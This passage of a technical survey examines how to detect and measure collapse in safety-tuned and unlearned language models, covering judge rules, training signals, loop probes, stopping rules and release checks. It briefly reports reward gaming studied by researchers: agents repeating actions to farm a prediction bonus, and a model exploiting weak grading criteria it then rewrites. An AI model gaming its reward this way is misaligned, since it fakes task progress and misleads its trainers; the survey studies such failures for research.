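*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) instructs its judge to count a reply as safe if it merely repeats a harmful goal and gives no usable help. The judge agreed with the authors' labels on 98.6% of replies. This rule works well if the only goal is to measure whether a reply could help someone do harm. It doesn't help detect collapse, because a model that echoes every request would count as safe.

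Depending on the judge, a collapsed model's safety score can therefore be too high or too low. If a developer changes judges between two checkpoints, the score could fall from nearly perfect to nearly zero even though the model's output hasn't changed.

### A three-way score

It is better to report three numbers: the shares of replies that are safe and coherent, unsafe and coherent, and broken. A combined failure count, like the one Dong and colleagues use, is easy to derive from these, but readers can't tell from that count alone whether a model gave ten sets of weapon instructions or wrote "Car" ten times.

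Some replies are both unsafe and broken. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge harmfulness and flag degenerate text separately. In one version of Llama-2 whose refusals they had deliberately suppressed, 97% of replies were unsafe and 19% were degenerate, so at least 16% were both.

A workable rule is to check for harm first. If a reply contains usable harmful instructions, it is unsafe even if it later turns into a loop, since a reader can still use the part that makes sense. If it contains none, the repetition measures and a gibberish judge determine whether it is broken. A reply shouldn't count as broken only because it reached the length limit.

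The following invented results come from two models that each answered 100 harmful requests:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and coherent | 88 | 15 |
| Unsafe and coherent | 10 | 3 |
| Broken | 2 | 82 |
| Two-way score (replies not unsafe) | 90% | 97% |
| Unsafe share of coherent replies | 10% | 17% |

The two-way score ranks Model B first, although B wrote proper refusals to only 15 requests. When B writes coherently, it is unsafe more often than Model A. B's 18 coherent replies are too few to prove that it is more dangerous, but the comparison removes the reason for thinking it is safer. More samples from B would help settle the question.

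Evaluators should run the same test on the reference model. They should also run a version with harmless requests, sorting the replies into helpful, refused and broken, because only harmless requests can show whether a model refuses everything.

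## Early warnings of collapse during training and generation

Scoring finished replies reveals a breakdown only after it has happened. A warning has to come while a developer can still change the training or stop a reply before it turns into a loop. For single replies, *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) defines the onset as the first token of the failure, and counts an alarm as a warning if it comes before the onset and as mere detection if it comes after.

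Lead time is how long before the onset of collapse the first alarm occurs. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy replies, or healthy training runs, that trigger an alarm. Lead time has to be judged alongside the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flags everything from the first step has a long lead time but can't distinguish healthy cases from collapsing ones.

During training, a warning's lead time also depends on which step counts as the onset of collapse. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) trained language-model agents on text-based household tasks, and many of them collapsed. In one run, the success rate began to decline steadily around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. An alarm at step 30 would have come about 15 steps before the decline began and 55 steps before the success rate reached zero, so lead times from different studies are hard to compare.

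Early warning matters because a collapsed run may not be recoverable. Wang removed the part of the algorithm that had caused the collapse and trained the collapsed agent for 50 more steps, but it did not recover. Phasing out the harmful reward while the agent was still improving prevented the collapse.

### Six signals from a training run

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a long series of reinforcement learning runs on one or a few GPUs, including many that failed. Verma reports that most failed runs show signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks.

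#### Entropy

Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy by itself, and Verma considers entropy the most predictive signal. In a typical collapse, entropy falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05, usually between steps 20 and 50, and it starts falling before the text is visibly worse. In the most dramatic case, Verma trained a model with 14 billion parameters to fix bugs in real code repositories. Its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens.

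A search agent's entropy declined more slowly, from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The agent kept proposing the same searches and stopped improving, though nothing crashed. It had started at less than half the entropy of the bug-fixing model, so an entropy cutoff that suits one task may be wrong for another. The highest entropy that a run sustained was 3.84 in one family of Verma's experiments and about 0.8 in another.

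Low entropy can also accompany success. One of Wang's healthy runs dipped to 0.095 while it was winning, and another reached 0.04 just before its success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. After collapse, entropy in Wang's agents climbed back to between 0.39 and 0.52, but they still solved nothing, so the latest value alone could make a ruined model look healthy.

#### Spread of rewards

GRPO stalls when all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, so a reward standard deviation near zero within each group is a warning even if the average reward looks good. Verma typically saw this between steps 30 and 80. The standard deviation can also fall near zero while the model still writes varied text, if the prompts are all either too easy or too hard. Steady entropy would suggest that explanation.

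Wang tracked a related number, the share of groups in which every attempt failed. In collapsing runs, this share started rising before the success rate reached zero, but reached 100% only at about the same time as the success rate hit zero. An alarm could therefore give early warning if it responded to the rise, but one set at 100% would only detect the collapse.

Rewards can also cluster at the extremes. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained models in rounds. In each round, the model writes grading criteria for a set of questions, then trains on answers that a judge scores against them. The trained model writes the criteria for the next round, so errors can build up, because a model that has learned to exploit weak criteria then writes the next set.

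Polarization is the share of rewards that are either 0 or at least 0.99. In a model with 30 billion parameters, it was 0.096 after the first round of training, 0.054 after the second and 0.195 after the third, which was above the warning line of 0.15. The model's average score on research and search tasks was still about 51 then. It fell to 22.7 after the fourth round, and training failed altogether in the fifth.

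Polarization therefore gave one round of warning, where a round is five passes through 1,000 prompts. A smaller model showed the same pattern, but two models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. The signal also needs rewards that give partial credit, because polarization is 1 from the start if every answer scores either 0 or 1.

#### KL divergence

KL divergence responds to any change in the model's outputs, good or bad. Verma reads a spike as a sign that the model is moving abruptly away from its starting point. In a slower failure, KL rises without limit while the reward rises and scores on separate test questions fall, typically over steps 100 to 300.

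The KL value depends on the reference model. Some training methods replace the reference with a recent checkpoint about every hundred steps. Verma warns that KL then no longer measures the distance from the original model.

This can mislead badly. In a hypothetical case, a model chooses between two tokens that each start with a probability of 0.5, and every round of training raises the first token's logit by 1.

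| Round | Probability of first token | KL from previous checkpoint | KL from original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

The model's output is close to certain by the fourth round, but its KL from the previous checkpoint has fallen to about a tenth of the first reading. Anyone watching only this KL would conclude that training was settling down. The mistake is easiest to make when each training round starts from the last checkpoint. Developers can avoid it by keeping a frozen copy of the original model and also logging the KL from that copy, whichever reference the training penalty uses.

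Small KL values are also sensitive to numerical precision. In one of Verma's tests, switching between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic changed a pass-or-fail decision.

#### Gradient norm

The gradient norm is the size of the gradient behind each update. A spike often comes before a numerical blow-up, and a fall toward zero can mean that the rewards no longer differ. The warning may be very short or absent. Verma describes runs on mixture-of-experts models (which send each token through only some parts of the network) that went from growing spikes to invalid numbers in under 50 steps. One wrong setting produced a norm of about a million on the first step.

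A small gradient doesn't prove that a model has collapsed. One of Wang's smallest models had a gradient norm of about 0.05 because it almost never solved its training puzzles, while a larger model on the same puzzles had a norm of about 1. A small gradient can also appear too late to serve as a warning. In the run that Mei and colleagues pushed too far, the gradient vanished in the fifth round, after task scores had collapsed in the fourth.

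#### Output length

Collapse can make outputs much shorter or much longer. The bug-fixing model ended up giving four-token answers, whereas a model in a repetition loop usually writes until it reaches the length limit. Length can also change for many harmless reasons, so a change in either direction should be checked by reading the outputs. Verma also saw answers grow steadily over steps 100 to 200 while accuracy stayed flat, but this was padding, not a breakdown of language.

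For agents, the number of actions can be more informative than the number of tokens. In a set of failing search-agent runs, the number of search-and-read turns per task spiked about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests, as a rule of thumb, treating 1.5 times the usual number of turns as a warning. This threshold comes from the same runs that revealed the pattern.

#### Malformed output

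Agents have to write commands in a format that a program can read. A rising share of unreadable commands suggests that the model is drifting away from the format it learned. If the errors appear only in evaluation, the more likely cause is that the training and evaluation systems format the prompt differently.

The rate of invalid actions cannot reveal collapse when a model's output becomes repetitive but stays valid. Wang replayed 12 episodes each from a collapsed agent and a healthy one. The collapsed agent repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21% for the healthy agent, and solved nothing. But only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3% of the healthy agent's.

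### From rules of thumb to a tested rule

Verma's range of 30 to 100 steps of warning is one author's summary of small-budget runs. Verma does not report how many healthy runs showed the same signals, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The range also seems to be measured from the start of the decline. The bug-fixing model's entropy fell in only 30 steps, so a 30-step warning would have had to come at the very start, when the decline still looked like ordinary learning.

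Verma describes a type of late collapse that follows about 80 stable steps and gives one bug-fixing run as the example, but elsewhere in the book reports that the same run collapsed at steps 18 to 22. The lead times are therefore rough estimates, but the signals are still worth logging because logging them takes little effort.

In a more careful test from Wang's study, household agents received a small extra reward for predicting their next observation. When every attempt at a task failed, the attempts often differed mainly in this extra reward, and GRPO magnified the differences by dividing by the standard deviation. Cutting the extra reward to a tenth had no effect because the division cancelled the cut.

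The agents responded by repeating the same actions until time ran out, which made their surroundings predictable. They predicted the results perfectly but completed no tasks. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle in theories of the mind about why a creature that tries to avoid surprise doesn't simply stay in a dark room.

Because entropy alone gave false alarms, Wang combined three conditions:

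- entropy has declined
- the accuracy of the agent's predictions has reached at least 0.95
- episodes have reached at least 95% of the maximum length

The rule uses the run's history because the three signs appear at different times. Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs, froze them, and then applied the rule once to 14 other runs. Three of those had collapsed, and the rule gave warnings 73, 53 and 13 steps before the collapse. Wang dated each collapse to the first check in a lasting stretch with success rates of 6.5% or less.

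The rule raised one alarm among the 11 healthy runs. That run never collapsed, but in a larger test it succeeded on 38.6% of tasks, below the 40.7% to 48.6% scored by three runs without any extra reward. The alarm may therefore have detected a real weakness, so Wang reports at most one false alarm.

Catching three out of three collapses is encouraging but weak evidence. A rule that catches only half of all collapses would catch three in a row one time in eight. The three runs also closely resembled the ones used to set the thresholds, with a different group size or a smaller extra reward. Wang had already used two of the eleven healthy runs in finding that entropy alone was unreliable, so only nine were fully independent. The rule was never tested on five later collapses, two of them on a shopping task.

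Requiring several signs at once reduces false alarms but can miss other kinds of collapse. Wang also trained larger, 8-billion-parameter models to write the correct predictions directly, with no reward for them. Two of the three runs collapsed. In the one Wang measured in detail, entropy fell from 0.45 to 0.03 and the text written at each step shrank from 179 tokens to 36. The rule could not have caught this collapse because the episodes did not get stuck at the maximum length.

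### Alarms during a single reply

A detector can also warn of collapse within a single reply by monitoring the model's internal activations as it writes. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built one for reasoning models that get stuck repeating sentences. Before the exact repetition begins, these models often repeatedly rephrase the same point, starting many sentences with "But" or "Wait". The hidden states of those sentences already move in a cycle.

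The detector averages the model's final-layer activations over each sentence. A linear classifier turns the average into a score x, which is higher when the state resembles the inside of a loop. The detector then keeps a running total:

S = max(0, previous S + x − r)

where r is the average score during normal reasoning. Suppose r is 0.2 and four sentences score 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0. The total goes from 0 to 0.7, 1.3 and 2.1. If the threshold is 1 and the total has to stay above it for two sentences, the alarm sounds at the fourth. One odd sentence followed by normal ones has little effect.

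Duan and colleagues tested the detector on eight models, using arithmetic and logic problems designed to provoke loops. It warned of 64% to 76% of the loops, on average about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead, with a false-alarm rate between 24% and 34%. When the total was not required to stay high, the detector caught more loops, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 40% and 62%. The method covers only repeated sentences, not repeated digits, which may be legitimate in a calculation.

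About half of the test answers contained loops, so the false-alarm rate looks less serious than it would be in practice. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers loop, and the detector catches 74% of them with a false-alarm rate of 24%. It would give 37 correct warnings and 228 false ones, so about six out of seven alarms would interrupt a healthy answer.

Recognizing a loop that has already started is much easier than predicting one. The same kind of classifier distinguished looping states from normal ones with more than 99% accuracy. De Negri and colleagues show how misleading such figures can be for anyone who wants an early warning.

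#### Alarms tested against a marked onset

De Negri and colleagues sampled ten replies to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Only a few percent of the replies fell into a loop that lasted to the limit of 4,096 tokens. A language model marked where each loop began, and people checked every test-set reply that had reached the limit. The researchers then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the activations at one layer. They set each probe's threshold so that no more than 5% of healthy replies in a separate set would trigger it.

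The probes were compared with simpler monitors that need no training, including one that measures how much of the recent text repeats earlier text. The table covers only looping replies in which the monitor raised an alarm, and gives the share in which the first alarm came before the looping began.

| Model | Probe | Repetition measure | Random alarms | Probe's median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
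| Apertus-8B | 66% | 30% | 25% | 172 tokens before onset |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 36% | 34% | 137 tokens before onset |
| Mistral-7B | 26% | 20% | 17% | 108 tokens after onset |

The probes gave useful warnings on Apertus and Llama. On Mistral they detected nearly every loop, but usually after it had started. The repetition measure, which needs text that already repeats, did little better than chance on all three models.

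Monitors of the model's confidence, including its entropy, gave early alarms less often than random monitors did. Confidence rises only when the model starts copying the previous cycle. This doesn't contradict Verma's advice, which concerns average entropy over many replies and training steps. That average can fall before a training run collapses, even if entropy gives no warning of a loop within a single reply.

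The usual measure of how well a classifier separates looping replies from healthy ones doesn't show any of these differences. On Apertus, the probe scored 0.9994 on this measure, where 1 is perfect. A rule that fires only when a reply reaches the length limit scored 0.9990, although it can't give early warning.

The probes were less reliable on prompts from two sources they had not been trained on, where the share of first alarms that came early fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. Training small adapters beneath the probe made it more reliable on unfamiliar prompts, but this requires running part of the model a second time. The probes may also respond partly to length, since loops in Apertus and Llama usually began after a healthy reply would have ended.

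Duan and colleagues report lead times roughly ten times as long, but their detector also raised false alarms about five times as often, and a detector that triggers more easily tends to give earlier warnings. They also measure lead time back from the start of visible repetition. De Negri and colleagues measure it from the first token of the first cycle, before any text has repeated, which makes every lead time shorter.

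### Using the signals in safety training

These lead times come from reasoning, search, coding and agent tasks, and safety training would change how several of the signals behave. Unlearning and DPO usually train on fixed texts, so they produce no rewards and no new outputs to measure. A developer can still log entropy, KL and the gradient norm, but to track output length or repetition, they have to pause training at regular intervals and have the model answer a fixed set of prompts.

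In unlearning experiments with gradient ascent, KL on the forget set and gradient norms both rose steeply, but those results don't show how many steps before collapse a fixed threshold would have triggered a warning. A drop in general ability can also be a false alarm. During partial model collapse, for example, the drop was temporary.

Some warning signs of collapse are also normal results of refusal training. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests should give short, predictable answers to them, and all the answers in a group may earn the same reward. The same changes would be much more suspicious on harmless requests. It therefore makes sense to log each signal separately for harmful and harmless requests, since an average over both could fall just because the model has learned to refuse the harmful ones.

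RMU and circuit breakers deliberately change the activations that a probe reads, so a threshold that worked for the original model may be wrong for the trained model. Before relying on the probe again, the developer would have to check its false-alarm rate on healthy replies from the trained model, and probably retrain the probe.

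## Stopping rules and checks before release

Developers can use a warning sign to stop a run only if they have decided in advance which reading is bad enough. Unlearning methods rarely help them decide. According to *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025), current objectives have no reliable stopping condition, so training itself doesn't show when a model has forgotten enough. Developers have to set their own stopping rule, and every rule depends on something they must know before training starts.

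| Rule | What the developer must know in advance | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed step budget | How many steps this model, dataset and learning rate need | The right number changes when any of them changes |
| Target forgetting score | How a model that never saw the data would score | Gibberish can reach the target, and a sound model may never reach it |
| Utility floor | Which test would show the damage | Multiple-choice tests miss broken writing |
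| Entropy floor | The healthy range for this model and task | Healthy runs can dip below it, and varied nonsense stays above it |
| Combined rule | A threshold for every part | An average can hide one very bad score |

### Step budgets

*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes an unlearning competition in which teams had to remove stories and biographies from two OLMo models. As baselines, the organizers ran four standard methods on both models, each for ten passes through the data at the same learning rate. The 7-billion-parameter model forgot too much, and the 1-billion-parameter model forgot too little.

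The organizers then ran each team's code on private data. One team's paper, *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), reports that the larger model's MMLU score fell from 0.509 to 0.275 at this stage. The private dataset was about twice the size of the public one, and the paper suggests that the method overfitted to it and that larger models need fewer update steps.

A step count also means little without the other settings. Singh and colleagues note that raising the learning rate or the forget-loss weight is an easy way to make a model forget more, but often breaks the model.

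### Forgetting targets

Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, build a target into the training, so that forgetting switches off once the model reaches it. The developer chooses a loss, α, that the model should reach on the forget set. At each step, the strength of the forgetting update, λ, changes to

max(0, λ + μ(α − current loss on the forget set))

where μ sets how quickly λ responds. Training on the retain set continues throughout. Suppose α is 3, μ is 0.5 and λ starts at 0. If the loss on the forget set is 1, 2.5, 4 and 4.5 at four successive steps, λ becomes 1, 1.25, 0.75 and 0. Forgetting continues briefly after the loss passes 3 and then stops, but it resumes if the loss drops back below 3.

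On the 1% TOFU task with Llama-3.2-1B, a GPT-based judge scored the model's answers to questions it should still answer. The overall score was 72.8 with this control and 57.3 without it. The gap was widest on questions about real authors, a subject close to the forgotten one, where the scores were 71.4 with the control and 41.4 without it. Adding the control to three other methods raised their scores by 2.4 to 4.5 points.

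Choi and colleagues tuned the unlearning methods, where possible, until the overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten answers was about 0.03 or less. In tests by Lu and colleagues, which used a different model and a larger forget set, a retrained model's fluent guesses had an overlap of 0.38. The 0.03 target is hard to defend because it seems to be below the overlap that real ignorance produces, and an incoherent reply meets it easily. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the best threshold may depend on the dataset, the model's size, the share of data to forget and the metric.

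#### Adding layers until the target is met

*Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) uses a target to decide how much of the network to change. The method scores each layer by dividing the size of its gradient on the forget set by the size of its gradient on the retain set. A layer with gradients of 6 and 2 scores 3, and one with gradients of 8 and 8 scores 1. The method trains the layer that scores 3 first, because changing it should do less harm to other knowledge.

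Training starts with a few high-scoring layers and leaves the rest frozen. If the model still reproduces too much of the forget set (the paper's example limit is an overlap of 0.05), the method unfreezes the next layer and trains again. Training stops when the model meets this limit or when it reaches its maximum length.

On TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap fell from 0.58 to 0.124, while the score for retained knowledge stayed at 0.290. Because 0.124 is well above 0.05, these runs presumably had a looser target or ran to the maximum length. The choice of layers may explain the good result more than the stopping rule does. Ranjan and colleagues warn that knowledge spread across many layers may force the method to keep expanding, which could damage other abilities.

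### When no stopping point works

A target can also be out of reach. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, measured how strongly unlearned models still favor the correct answer. Their measure, the margin, is

ln p(correct token) − ln p(most likely other token)

taken at the point in each answer where the model is least certain. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 the margin is 1.1, and with 0.01 and 0.9 it is −4.5.

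One study applied fourteen unlearning methods to models of three sizes. In 41 of the 42 combinations, the margin stayed above that of a model retrained without the forget set. The exception was gradient difference on the largest model, whose general performance had collapsed. A rule requiring the margin to fall to the retrained model's level would have accepted only this collapsed model.

Yin and colleagues then added a short extra round of training that keeps pushing the margin down, with a KL penalty on ordinary instructions to limit the damage. The forgotten answers became harder to bring back through further training, but average performance on TOFU's other questions fell from 0.27 to 0.11. Stopping earlier was an obvious thing to try. The table gives this utility score for three of the five methods in their sweep, all on Llama-3.2-1B:

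| Extra training | Gradient difference | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (80 steps) | 0.109 | 0.211 | 0.179 |
| 20 steps | 0.000 | 0.138 | 0.005 |
| 40 steps | 0.000 | 0.130 | 0.032 |
| Stop when margin is 2 below the retrained model's | 0.000 | 0.183 | 0.079 |
| Stop at 5 below | 0.000 | 0.236 | 0.002 |
| Stop at 10 below | 0.000 | 0.212 | 0.010 |
| Default length, KL penalty 4 times stronger | 0.221 | 0.198 | 0.163 |
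| Default length, KL penalty 10 times stronger | 0.105 | 0.242 | 0.085 |

Gradient difference did most of its damage early in training. If the problem were simply training for too long, the shorter runs should have scored higher than the default, but their utility was zero in all five cases. The longest run had recovered slightly. Utility is a harmonic mean of nine measurements and falls to zero if any one of them does, so a zero doesn't mean that the model had lost every ability. However, one printed answer from a model trained this way was only a string of question marks and apostrophes.

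Yin and colleagues conclude that the training targeted the wrong tokens, including ones the forgotten answers share with ordinary text. Quadrupling the KL penalty doubled the utility score for gradient difference but made SimNPO's forgetting much easier to reverse. A stopping rule only helps the developer choose among the checkpoints a run produces, so if all of them are bad, the developer has to change the loss.

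### Floors and combined scores

The SemEval competition required a 7-billion-parameter model to keep its MMLU score above 0.371, 75% of its starting score, to exclude methods such as gradient ascent that make a model forget by ruining it. The final score was the average of the forgetting, privacy and MMLU scores. Without the MMLU minimum, a team whose MMLU score fell to 0.275 would have won with an average of 0.711, compared with the official winner's 0.706.

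An arithmetic mean lets an excellent forgetting score make up for a ruined model. A harmonic mean of the same three numbers would have given the disqualified team 0.52 and the winner 0.65, so the choice of average matters even with no floor. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) uses a combined score that credits forgetting only to the extent that it doesn't worsen performance on the retain set. The paper also reports MMLU, repetitiveness and a comparison of written answers, but uses them to check for damage rather than as optimization targets.

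A floor on a benchmark score is useful only if the model starts well above the score it would get by guessing. Ramakrishna and colleagues set no MMLU floor for the smaller model because its score was already close to guessing, and the team that was disqualified with the larger model came second with the smaller one. In tests by Singh and colleagues, the SimNPO model lost nearly every comparison of written answers, yet it would have passed an MMLU floor. A floor on the quality of written answers would be safer. It should apply to the final checkpoint, since a model trained with a method such as partial model collapse can lose general ability for a while and then recover it.

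### Choosing a checkpoint by entropy

Developers often fine-tune a model on example answers, pick the most accurate checkpoint and continue with reinforcement learning. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, found a case where the most accurate checkpoint was the worst starting point. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a coding model, for different lengths of time and then trained each checkpoint for 400 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO.

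The table shows the chance before GRPO that one program passes all its tests, and the best chance during GRPO that at least one of ten programs does. Both are averages over three seeds. The entropy figures come from one seed, and an asterisk marks a warning.

| Passes of fine-tuning | Pass rate before GRPO | Entropy before GRPO | Entropy lost by step 150 | Best score during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
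| 1.0 | 0.151 | 0.249 | 24% | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163* | 44% | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.159 | 0.137* | 56%* | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.173 | 0.192 | 28% | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.187 | 0.120* | 64%* | 0.481 |

The checkpoint that was most accurate before GRPO was the worst after it in every seed. Aphale and Liu trace this to groups in which every answer earns the same reward, which give no training signal. With a pass rate of p and eight answers per group, the share of such groups is (1 − p)⁸ + p⁸. For the last checkpoint, this share was about 19% at the start of GRPO. By step 200, the pass rate had dropped to 0.02 and the share had risen to 85%.

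The test flags a checkpoint before GRPO if its entropy is below 0.18, and flags a run during GRPO if it loses more than half of its entropy between steps 10 and 150. Across 15 observations (five checkpoints with three seeds each), entropy before GRPO had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the best score. The pass rate was a slightly stronger predictor, with a correlation of −0.75, but higher pass rates went with lower best scores, the opposite of what developers assume.

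Stopping a flagged run at step 150 saves 62.5% of the compute for a full run, since it skips 250 of the 400 steps. If two of the five runs are flagged and stopped, the saving is 25% of the total.

The table shows serious errors. Neither stage flags the checkpoint at 3.8 passes, which came second to last. The entropy check flags the checkpoint at 1.9 passes, even though it had the highest score after GRPO in a more thorough test and is the one Aphale and Liu recommend.

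They also fitted both thresholds to this one model family. Four checkpoints of a DeepSeek model had average entropy above 0.18 and improved slightly with GRPO, which is consistent with the rule, but the lowest was at 0.185. High entropy also doesn't guarantee good results from GRPO. Label smoothing, which raises entropy by training a model to leave some probability on every token, raised the pass rate before GRPO to 0.600 but cut the best score during GRPO to 0.214.

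These were code models, and a program checked every answer. It is unknown whether the same test would help a developer choose a safety-tuned checkpoint for RLHF. The developer could easily make the same mistake, though, because the checkpoint with the fewest unsafe replies may be the one that has started to repeat itself.

### Why one training run is not enough

A stopping rule that works once may have worked by chance. *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two sources of chance variation. The training seed fixes the random choices made while training the original model, and the unlearning seed fixes those made while removing data from it. Researchers often repeat only the unlearning, starting from the same trained model each time.

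If T is the variance due to the original model and U the variance due to unlearning, the average over I original models with J unlearning runs each has a variance of

(T + U/J) / I

Suppose T is 9 and U is 4. Ten unlearning runs on one original model give a variance of 9.4, and more runs on that model can't bring it below 9. One run on each of ten original models gives a variance of 1.3.

In image classifiers, with 75 training seeds and ten unlearning seeds for each, results usually depended more on the original model than on the unlearning seed. One unlearning method is deterministic, but its accuracy on the forgotten class still had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points across different original models.

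Lanyon and colleagues also ran a small language-model test, using Llama-3.2-1B on the 1% TOFU task with five training seeds. Under gradient ascent, both general performance and forget quality varied across nearly the whole possible range. Training each new starting model took about ten minutes, so there is little reason to use only one at this scale. For a large commercial model, a developer might be able to repeat the fine-tuning stage two or three times.

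Training with several seeds shows whether a recipe and its stopping rule are reliable, but it doesn't guarantee that the checkpoint users will get is sound, so that checkpoint still needs its own test.

### How many prompts to test

If a model breaks on 1% of prompts, the chance of seeing no broken output in n independent prompts is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. A developer who sees no failures in 299 prompts can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 prompts with no failures. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives the approximate upper limit on the rate.

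If one output fails, the developer needs 473 prompts to support the same claim that the failure rate is below 1%. If the detector catches only nine in ten broken outputs, a clean result on 299 prompts shows only that the true rate is below about 1.1%.

The prompts must be independent and resemble what users will ask. A hundred replies to each of three prompts are not 300 independent tests, because a model may fail on only one kind of prompt. Pooling results across conditions causes a similar problem. If a developer divides 299 prompts among three decoding settings and four languages, each combination gets about 25, and seeing no failures in one combination is compatible with a failure rate of up to 11% there.

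Testing many checkpoints makes it likely that a faulty one will pass by chance. If 20 checkpoints each break on 1% of prompts, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through 299 prompts without a failure. The developer should retest the chosen checkpoint on new prompts.

Zero failures may be the wrong standard for a model family that sometimes loops without any safety training. The useful test is then to compare the tuned model's failure rate with the reference model's, which takes more data. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly 1,140 replies from each model.

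### A release check

The final test should use the version of the model that users will get, which is often quantized. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a limited set of values, which can undo small changes. For example, if the allowed values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both round to 0.5 and the change disappears, while a move to 0.56 would round to 0.6 and still change the stored weight.

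When Ranjan and colleagues stored their unlearned Llama model in 4 bits, its overlap with the forgotten text rose from 0.124 to 0.244 and its score for retained knowledge fell from 0.290 to 0.204. They didn't count loops or nonsense, but rounding the weights could plausibly affect loops as well, since a loop can start from a choice between two almost equally likely tokens.

The table sets out a possible release check. Its last column shows what the supporting experiments left untested.

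| Check | Reason for including it | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers to ordinary, harmful and harmless but harmful-sounding prompts | Models with equal MMLU scores wrote answers of very different quality | Long conversations |
| Greedy decoding, the recommended settings and unrestricted sampling | An ordinary Llama model looped far more often under greedy decoding than with top-p sampling | The same comparison after safety training |
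| Every major language of the expected users | A retain set in one language may not protect the others | Rates of broken text by language |
| Replies up to the real length limit | In two open models, loops usually began after a healthy reply would have ended | Long replies after safety training |
| The quantized version | Rounding weakened both forgetting and retained knowledge | Loops and nonsense |

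Only the first check has direct support from experiments on safety training. The reason for testing several languages is inferred from how retain losses work. Nobody has shown that the five checks together catch every kind of collapse.

A developer testing three decoding settings in four languages needs 299 replies for each of the 12 combinations, or 3,588 in total, to support a 1% limit in every combination. The quantized reference model should answer the same prompts. The developer should count safe, unsafe and broken replies separately, and should also keep a separate count of refusals of harmless requests.

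Suppose the new model breaks on 6 of 299 prompts in one language and the reference model breaks on 1. If both had the same true rate, a split at least this bad for the new model would occur about 6% of the time, so the developer should collect more replies in that language before deciding. If the difference persists, the checkpoint fails, even if its average over all twelve combinations looks fine.

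## Whether collapsed models keep unsafe knowledge and behavior

After safety training breaks a model, the developer might discard the checkpoint or try to repair it, and someone else might already have a copy. How dangerous the broken model is depends on whether the unsafe knowledge is still in the weights, whether anyone can extract it and with how much effort, and whether the model still behaves unsafely on prompts where it writes coherently.

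Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removing knowledge from a model. Suppose a model learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Unlearning has removed this fact only if the final weights would have been the same, apart from chance, had the true year been 1949. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer must be zero, so nobody could work out the answer from the weights.

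Broken or evasive output doesn't show whether a collapsed model has kept unsafe knowledge, because a model can hold information that never reaches its output. Suppose that one number in the model's last hidden state records a supposedly forgotten answer, and that the final layer adds this number equally to every logit. If the number is 5, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 7, 6 and 5, but softmax gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 in both cases. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally, under simplified assumptions, that the final layer can reduce what the output reveals to zero while the hidden state still holds as much information as before.

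Researchers therefore use a relearning test, which trains the unlearned model briefly and measures how much of the removed knowledge returns.

### Four possible outcomes

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify unlearned models by whether general ability collapsed and whether relearning restores the forgotten material:

| | Relearning restores it | Relearning does not restore it |
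|---|---|---|
| General ability collapsed | Reversible collapse | Irreversible collapse |
| General ability survived | Shallow forgetting | Lasting, selective forgetting |

Lasting, selective forgetting is the goal of unlearning. In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues found only the other three outcomes.

They made Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, forget scientific abstracts and computer code over 100 successive requests. They then fine-tuned it briefly on all the forgotten data. The table gives percent accuracy after unlearning, followed by percent accuracy after relearning. The original model scored 78.9 on the forget set and 65.5 on the retain set.

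| Method | Learning rate | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000003 | 16.8 / 80.8 | 14.4 / 65.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000005 | 9.1 / 80.0 | 6.2 / 65.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00003 | 0.0 / 2.1 | 0.0 / 1.8 |
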